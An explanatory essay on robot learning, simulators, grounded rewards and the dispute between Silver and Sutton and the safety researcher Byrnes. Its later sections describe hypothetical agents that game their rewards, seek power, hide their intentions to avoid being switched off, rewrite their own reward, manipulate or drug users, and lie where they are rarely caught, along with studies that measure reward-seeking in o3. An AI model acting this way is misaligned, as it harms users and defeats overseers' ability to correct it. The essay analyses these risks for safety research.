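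Some researchers have also stopped training policies on hand-collected examples. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes robot programs and improves them after seeing what happens. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent that learns tasks such as precise insertion by trial and error, without demonstrations of the movements. Both systems explore much more than a robot that copies people, but only to find ways of doing a task that someone has set.

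### Practising in the world or in a simulator

Robots practise slowly and break things, so a growing number of researchers would rather move trial and error into simulators. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), Vedder predicts that robots will follow language models, whose training began with imitation and now uses most of its compute for trial and error. Vedder argues that human corrections can't make robots reliable because people would have to supply them for every new task. Imitation also teaches models the wrong causes, as in Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog. Vedder proposes copying real scenes into a traditional simulator (presumably not a world model trained on video), letting the robot practise there, and transferring what it learns to the real world.

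The results from the robot fleet support Vedder on corrections. Corrections account for 44.7 of the 61 percentage points that the robots gained after copying demonstrations, and a person had to provide each correction. But the fleet then gained the last 16.3 points in the real world without any more corrections, so the human effort that corrections require is not by itself a reason to use a simulator.

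*Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (Jang, 2021) gives more practical reasons for using simulation. Simulated experiments are easier to repeat, nobody gets hurt, and researchers don't have to maintain thousands of robots that wear out at different rates. Jang had once opposed simulation on principle but came to favor it after three years on a project that worked mostly with real robots. Researchers can also easily regenerate simulated data whenever they change the code. The reward is much easier to compute too, because a simulator records the exact position of every object. It can check whether the cup is on the shelf without a judge that mistakes one failure in ten for a success.

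The approach has worked best for walking. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common method in which a simulated "teacher" learns by trial and error using information a real robot wouldn't have, such as the exact terrain. A "student" then learns the same behavior using only recent joint and balance readings, which are available on a real robot. Handling objects is harder, though *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* cites an Nvidia robot that learned to open doors in simulation, after many difficulties.

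Those who favour real practice answer that a simulator teaches the robot about the simulator. Another set of course notes, Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, puts the problem in two equations:

x(t+1) = f_sim(x(t), u(t), e) in the simulator

x(t+1) = f_real(x(t), u(t)) in the world

Here x is the state, u is the action and e stands for settings such as the mass of an object. The gap between simulation and reality is the difference between the two results. Designers can vary e so that the robot learns to cope with many masses, but this doesn't help with effects that f_sim leaves out.

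On Cloos and colleagues' island, a thrown block kept only 35% of the thrower's velocity. A real block would keep all of it, so a robot that relied on what the agents learned about throwing would miss. For similar reasons, Amin and colleagues let their robots practise on real cloth, cardboard and coffee, where the robots could correct the mistakes they actually made.

The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) uses a method similar to Vedder's plan, starting with a few real demonstrations and then running the policy in a digital copy of the scene to find where it fails. This seems the better use of a robot's time when people can describe and model the task well, because the millions of attempts can be run in simulation and the real robot can be used to check the result.

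The case for simulators is weaker for a robot that has to explore an unfamiliar place. Simulated rooms, like recordings of other rooms, could teach it how to explore but not which way this lamp is wired. A simulated copy of the room would have to include the wiring, and its maker would have to try the real switch to find that out.

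## Rewards taken from the world and the dispute over their safety

People supply most of what robots learn from today, including demonstrations and judgements of success. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents trained mainly on human data and judgement are unlikely to surpass people in many important areas. They want agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions and to earn rewards for measured effects on the world.

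Their main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A household has nothing as reliable as a proof checker, so the proposal depends on finding other signals worth maximising.

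### Streams and grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton's agents would have a stream of experience, an unbroken sequence of observations and actions lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot typically answers a question and carries little over into the next conversation. This stream is much like the uninterrupted lifetime that Meinert and colleagues ask for. A health agent could follow someone's sleep and diet for many months and change its advice as trends appeared. Over such a long period, a step can be right even if it brings no benefit, or does some harm, at the time.

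The rewards would be grounded, meaning that they measure consequences. Silver and Sutton contrast this with human prejudgement, where an expert judges a proposed action without seeing its result. For example, approving a cake recipe after reading it is a prejudgement, while eating the cake and reporting that it was tasty provides a grounded reward. An agent that learns only from prejudgements can't discover a recipe that works but looks wrong to the expert. By this definition, the operators who marked folded shirts were already giving grounded rewards, because they looked at the result.

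Silver and Sutton list many signals that don't require anyone's opinion, including heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profit and energy use. They repeat the "reward is enough" argument that maximising even one such signal might produce broad intelligence, but they accept that an agent with one fixed signal doesn't seem to let users direct it towards their own goals.

### Two levels of optimisation

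Their solution is a reward function that users can steer. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. Users can also report how satisfied they are, and the program uses these reports to adjust the network.

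The agent and its reward therefore both change over time. Write w for the network's settings and r_w for the reward it computes. One way to put the proposal in symbols is

lower level: π_w = the policy that maximises E[Σ γᵗ r_w(t)]

upper level: w* = the w whose policy π_w gets the best feedback from the user

Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward had the same structure, but used the number of worms the bird ate instead of the user's feedback. This structure is attractive because measurements arrive all day, while the user only has to comment now and then.

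Suppose the fitness reward starts as 1 point per thousand steps plus 1 point per hour of sleep. A hard training plan leads to 14,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep a day, which is worth 20 points. A gentler plan leads to 9,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, which is worth 17. The agent recommends the hard plan, and the user reports feeling exhausted, so the program raises the reward for sleep to 3 points per hour. The hard plan is now worth 14 + 18 = 32 points and the gentler plan is worth 9 + 24 = 33, so the agent recommends the gentler plan instead.

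This reward is based on a user's goal, so the robot in the room with the lamp, the screen and the box has nothing to maximise until somebody has one. Silver and Sutton expect better methods for exploring the real world to follow, but they don't propose one.

### A company built on the idea

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to start Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London (Fortune, 2026). In April it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest seed investment according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*. Kahn reports that the company's stated mission is to create superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its head of reinforcement learning, Junhyuk Oh, was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new learning algorithms, which Kahn takes as a sign that the company will try to automate part of its own research.

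*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills. Silver says the aim is to build "systems that discover new knowledge for themselves". The system would have no pre-training and would not imitate anyone, going further than AlphaProof, which started from human proofs. Some of its experience will be simulated. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which is helping to build the training infrastructure, expects a shift towards models that learn through simulation as well as experience.

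### Byrnes's objection

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes works full-time on aligning agents of this kind. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning, but he expects their reward function to produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die.

The first is that a reward written in code differs from what its designer meant. The fitness reward counts the steps that a tracker records, so an agent could raise it by taking the tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent rewarded for points spun in circles instead of following the course.

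The second premise is that a strong optimiser will find the difference. A weak agent would never think of the paint shaker, but a much stronger one, rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results in five years, could earn or steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner. Money and staying switched on help with most long-term goals, so the agent could also seek power as a means to an end, even though its reward, unlike empowerment, doesn't directly encourage this.

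Even a perfect reward would leave a second gap, because an agent that plans ahead chooses between plans using its value function, a learned forecast of future reward that can be wrong about a plan unlike any it has tried. The reward normally corrects the forecast afterwards, but that is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward. Byrnes finds the clearest examples in people. Someone who refuses an addictive drug is acting on a forecast over an immediate reward, and some people with alcoholism take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward.

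Third, the usual way of fixing such faults eventually stops working. Today, researchers train an agent, turn it off if they don't like what it does, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this loop to keep producing impressive and profitable agents for a long time. But an agent that plans well enough will plan around being turned off, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It could hide its intentions until nobody can stop it. Byrnes adds that an early, clumsy attempt at concealment would probably not serve as a warning, because the researchers would train away the visible behaviour and think they had solved the problem.

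The fourth premise is that the user's feedback is one more measurement. An agent rewarded for satisfaction reports can get better ones by threatening or manipulating the user, and an agent penalised for signs of distress can suppress the signs. Adjusting the weights doesn't solve this. A plan in which the paint shaker records 40,000 steps while the user sleeps for 8 hours earns more than the gentler plan under every weighting that gives steps a positive value. If the weight on steps were zero, the agent could still raise recorded sleep by drugging the user. Byrnes imagines a reward function with a hundred such weights and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit", because every setting is dangerous.

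People don't usually treat others this way, and neither do current language models. Byrnes thinks this is because most people have innate social drives, and language models inherit much of their behaviour from human writing. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would have neither protection by default. Ineffable's plan to do without imitation would completely remove the protection that comes from human writing.

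Existing systems give plenty of support to the first two premises. The robot that practised fitting a nut earned rising rewards from its judge without ever completing the task. The third premise is a prediction about agents that don't exist yet, though it follows fairly directly from the assumption that the agent plans well and wants something its designers don't. Byrnes gives examples to support the claim that every reward in the pit is dangerous. He also invites anyone to write down a reward so that he can explain how an agent would game it. That is a reasonable way to test proposals, but it doesn't prove that a safe reward can't exist, and he thinks one probably does.

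### Replies to the objection

Silver and Sutton discussed safety in their chapter before Byrnes wrote. They concede that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They also think learning from experience has three safety benefits.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt to changes such as hardware failure. It could also notice that it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. Byrnes would say that noticing distress is different from caring about it, since a hunter can understand an animal's fear very well. If the agent loses reward when a program detects distress, it has a reason to avoid causing detectable distress, but also to stop the program from detecting it.

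The reward function can adapt too. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that, much as people revise the targets they set each other when they see somebody gaming them. They also say that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that the problem needs an enormous amount of research and that he doesn't claim to have the answers. Gradual correction is a good answer to this worry while people can still observe and overrule the agents, so the disagreement is mostly about what happens when they no longer can.

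Physical experiments take time, which may slow down AI self-improvement. Nobody can finish a drug trial overnight, even if an AI designed the drug. The slowdown is smaller when the agent can learn in a simulator that runs faster than the world, or from a fleet of robots that collect experience in parallel.

Byrnes considers the simpler fix of rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent with that reward has much less reason to disempower anyone. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a related method called MONA, but Byrnes finds it too limiting because it gives up long-term planning, one of the main attractions of learning from a stream.

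In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader argues that reward hacking would hold back capabilities as well. If an agent writes research papers that look good but don't work, the reader says, nobody can use it to speed up research, so companies will have to solve the problem before their agents become extremely capable. Recent experience with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gives this some support, since the reader and Byrnes both expected companies to fix its dishonesty fairly soon, and Byrnes thought ordinary retraining would be enough.

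Byrnes replies that a company can get useful work from an agent without solving the deeper problem. Suppose a person holds a reward button and presses it only after the agent has earned a billion dollars, the money is in the bank and a waiting period has passed. The person doesn't need to understand how the agent did it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would be very profitable, but it would want the button pressed and would cooperate only until it could take the button for itself.

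Much of their disagreement is about whether people can check alignment research. The reader thinks that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, and that people could therefore safely use AI to do alignment research. Byrnes thinks alignment research is an exception, because experts in the field have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct. An agent rewarded for convincing them could earn its reward with a wrong argument.

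A different commenter expects patches to work in every case that researchers test, until one day they fail. Someone replies that the danger depends on how capable AI has become by then. If patches fail early, companies will have to invest in alignment. If they hold until AI is well beyond human researchers, people can use AI to find a better solution in time. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can already automate AI research but can't yet do reliable alignment research.

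### Designing the reward function

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that reinforcement learning textbooks spend nearly all their pages on how to maximise a reward and only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change what the agent learns. If AlphaZero had received +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same program would have become superhuman at losing. Researchers have studied rewards more than Byrnes's complaint suggests, as the 24 rewards in Keller and colleagues' benchmark show, but they have mostly asked which ones make an agent explore or finish a task. Byrnes wants to know which reward, if any, would make an agent care about people.

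He illustrates the difficulty with lying. In practice, a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught, because the program can penalize only the lies it detects. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 point, and getting caught loses it 10. If the program catches half of all lies, each lie yields 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4 points on average, so the agent stops lying. But if the agent finds a kind of lie that the program catches only 5% of the time, each one yields 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average. With a penalty of 100, that kind of lie would lose points on average, but any lie that the program catches less than 1% of the time would still gain them.

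Byrnes's *Reward Function Design*, a companion piece from the same month, calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Rewards based on heart rate and exam results are behaviourist. He argues that such rewards eventually lead to agents that scheme, because undetected bad behaviour still earns reward. His example of a reward that isn't behaviourist is curiosity. A curiosity reward such as information gain depends on what the agent believes, so two robots that make the same movements can receive different rewards. But it measures only the agent's learning and doesn't take anyone's welfare into account.

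Byrnes models a better reward on human social instinct. He hypothesizes that the brain's reward circuits respond to thoughts as well as events. Someone who sees a large spider and then closes their eyes doesn't feel safe, because believing that the spider is nearby is itself unpleasant. In the same way, a person can feel bad about the suffering of a friend a thousand miles away, which Byrnes calls sympathy reward. Approval reward is the pleasure of being admired or of imagining it, and he suspects that some people think about how others see them ten thousand times a day. A person who could steal without being caught may therefore still feel ashamed at the thought of it. A robot with this kind of reward would lose points while considering a plan that hurts somebody, even if nobody would ever find out.

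Copying these instincts is a long way off. Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the relevant part of the brain works and that his account needs much more experimental data. When a reader asked why neuroscientists think the brain has a reward function, he answered that the idea is controversial, partly because people define reinforcement learning differently. The instincts also don't reliably make people good. Byrnes connects sympathy reward with dehumanisation and approval reward with status-seeking. A program that reads an agent's thoughts is another measurement, so a strong enough optimiser might learn to think in ways that the program misses.

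Some readers object to Byrnes's reasons for focusing on this kind of agent. He points out that a person learns to drive in about a week with little instruction, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. One commenter replies that the learner has already spent years around cars, and that society redesigned its roads and signs for human drivers over more than a century. Another concludes that this preparation, rather than a better reward function, explains most of the gap. A third accepts the call for more research but thinks it applies equally to language models, whose designers use reinforcement learning to select among behaviours the model learned from text.

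### Whether trained systems pursue the reward itself

Byrnes's button-pressing agent pursues the reward itself, but Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that an agent can also exploit a faulty reward without reasoning about reward at all. He uses "reward-hacking" for unintended behaviour that earns a high reward, and "reward-seeking" for when a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. The spinning boat is an example of reward-hacking alone. A coding model is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking if it considers faking its test results and decides against it because a grader would probably notice, so that it behaves well only as long as it expects somebody to check.

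Good behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a model is a reward-seeker. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) test for reward-seeking by changing what the model believes. Suppose they train a model on invented documents saying that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop in code, and the model starts to write loops that way. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users want the same thing. To separate these explanations, the researchers teach the model that the grader prefers one style and the users or developers prefer another.

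They applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blogger who writes as vigji tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open language model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why. The evidence therefore shows that reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward, but not that it usually does.

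*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during this kind of training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. A simple case makes this plausible. If a model practises one task 1,000 times, a trick specific to that task can be rewarded 1,000 times. If it practises 100 tasks ten times each, each such trick can be rewarded only ten times, but the habit of working out what the grader wants can still be rewarded 1,000 times.

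That logic should also apply to robots, because it doesn't depend on language. This is a concern for robotics, where researchers want more varied practice so that robots can cope with unfamiliar homes. If the same vision-language model judges every task, learning what passes for success with that model would raise a robot's reward on all of them.

Højmark and colleagues' result carries over less directly to robots. Their method changes a model's beliefs through text, and o3 was trained on a great deal of text about graders and rewards. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may have some of the same knowledge, but the robots that hovered or fumbled in front of a judge give no sign of having reasoned about the judge. A superlearner trained without human text would begin with no concept of a grader, but it could acquire one from experience if its world model became good enough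 to include the equipment that produces its reward. Nobody has yet tested a physical robot for reward-seeking.

### Harm done in order to learn

An agent that explores can also do damage when nothing is wrong with its reward, because it doesn't yet know what its actions do. Suppose the box in the robot's room is equally likely to hold a bell or a wine glass. A hard shake shows which it is but would break a glass. A gentle tilt never breaks anything, but if the box holds a bell, it rings only half the time. The hard shake gives the robot 1 bit of information straight away, while five gentle tilts give it 0.90 bits in total. A robot rewarded for information gain, with any discounting, will therefore shake the box hard.

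The designer could subtract a penalty for breaking the glass. The robot expects a shake to break the glass half the time, so if the future isn't discounted, any penalty above about 0.2 bits makes five tilts better than a shake. But the penalty only works if the designer thought of breakages in advance, the robot can detect them, and its world model predicts that a hard shake might break the glass. Pretraining on video could help with the last condition, because recordings contain many broken glasses and the robot could learn from them that glass breaks without breaking any itself. An agent that learns everything from its own experience, as Ineffable plans, would have to find out by breaking something, even if only in a simulator.

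Designers can also limit a robot's actions outside the reward. The motor controller can block any command above a certain force or speed, or keep the arm away from the stove, whatever the policy outputs. This also suits designers who want safety to come before everything else, a priority that Vamplew and colleagues showed a single number can't express. But a force limit low enough to protect a wine glass may also stop the robot from opening a stiff drawer. A limit on damage in general is harder to set. If the robot may act only when it is certain that nothing will break, it may never open a cupboard. If the designer allows a small expected amount of damage, the robot needs a reliable estimate of that amount before it has any experience.

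A robot can break thousands of glasses in a simulator without breaking any real ones, but it learns only about the dangers that somebody put into the simulator. If the simulated glasses never break, the robot could even learn that shaking boxes is harmless.

The remaining option is to let the robot explore the real world where mistakes do little harm. The Sony robot dog learned on a baby's play mat, and Fang and colleagues' arm had a table with sturdy objects and people nearby to rescue it. Toddlers explore under similar conditions, with a parent in the room and the knives out of reach. The protected environment has to include software as well as physical objects, as Cloos and colleagues found with their island agents.

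None of these measures would satisfy Byrnes for a very capable agent, which might behave well in the playroom to be let out. For today's robots, the more immediate problem is that a robot can't learn about stairs in a playroom that has none. Designers could add hazards one at a time, starting with a low step onto a padded floor.
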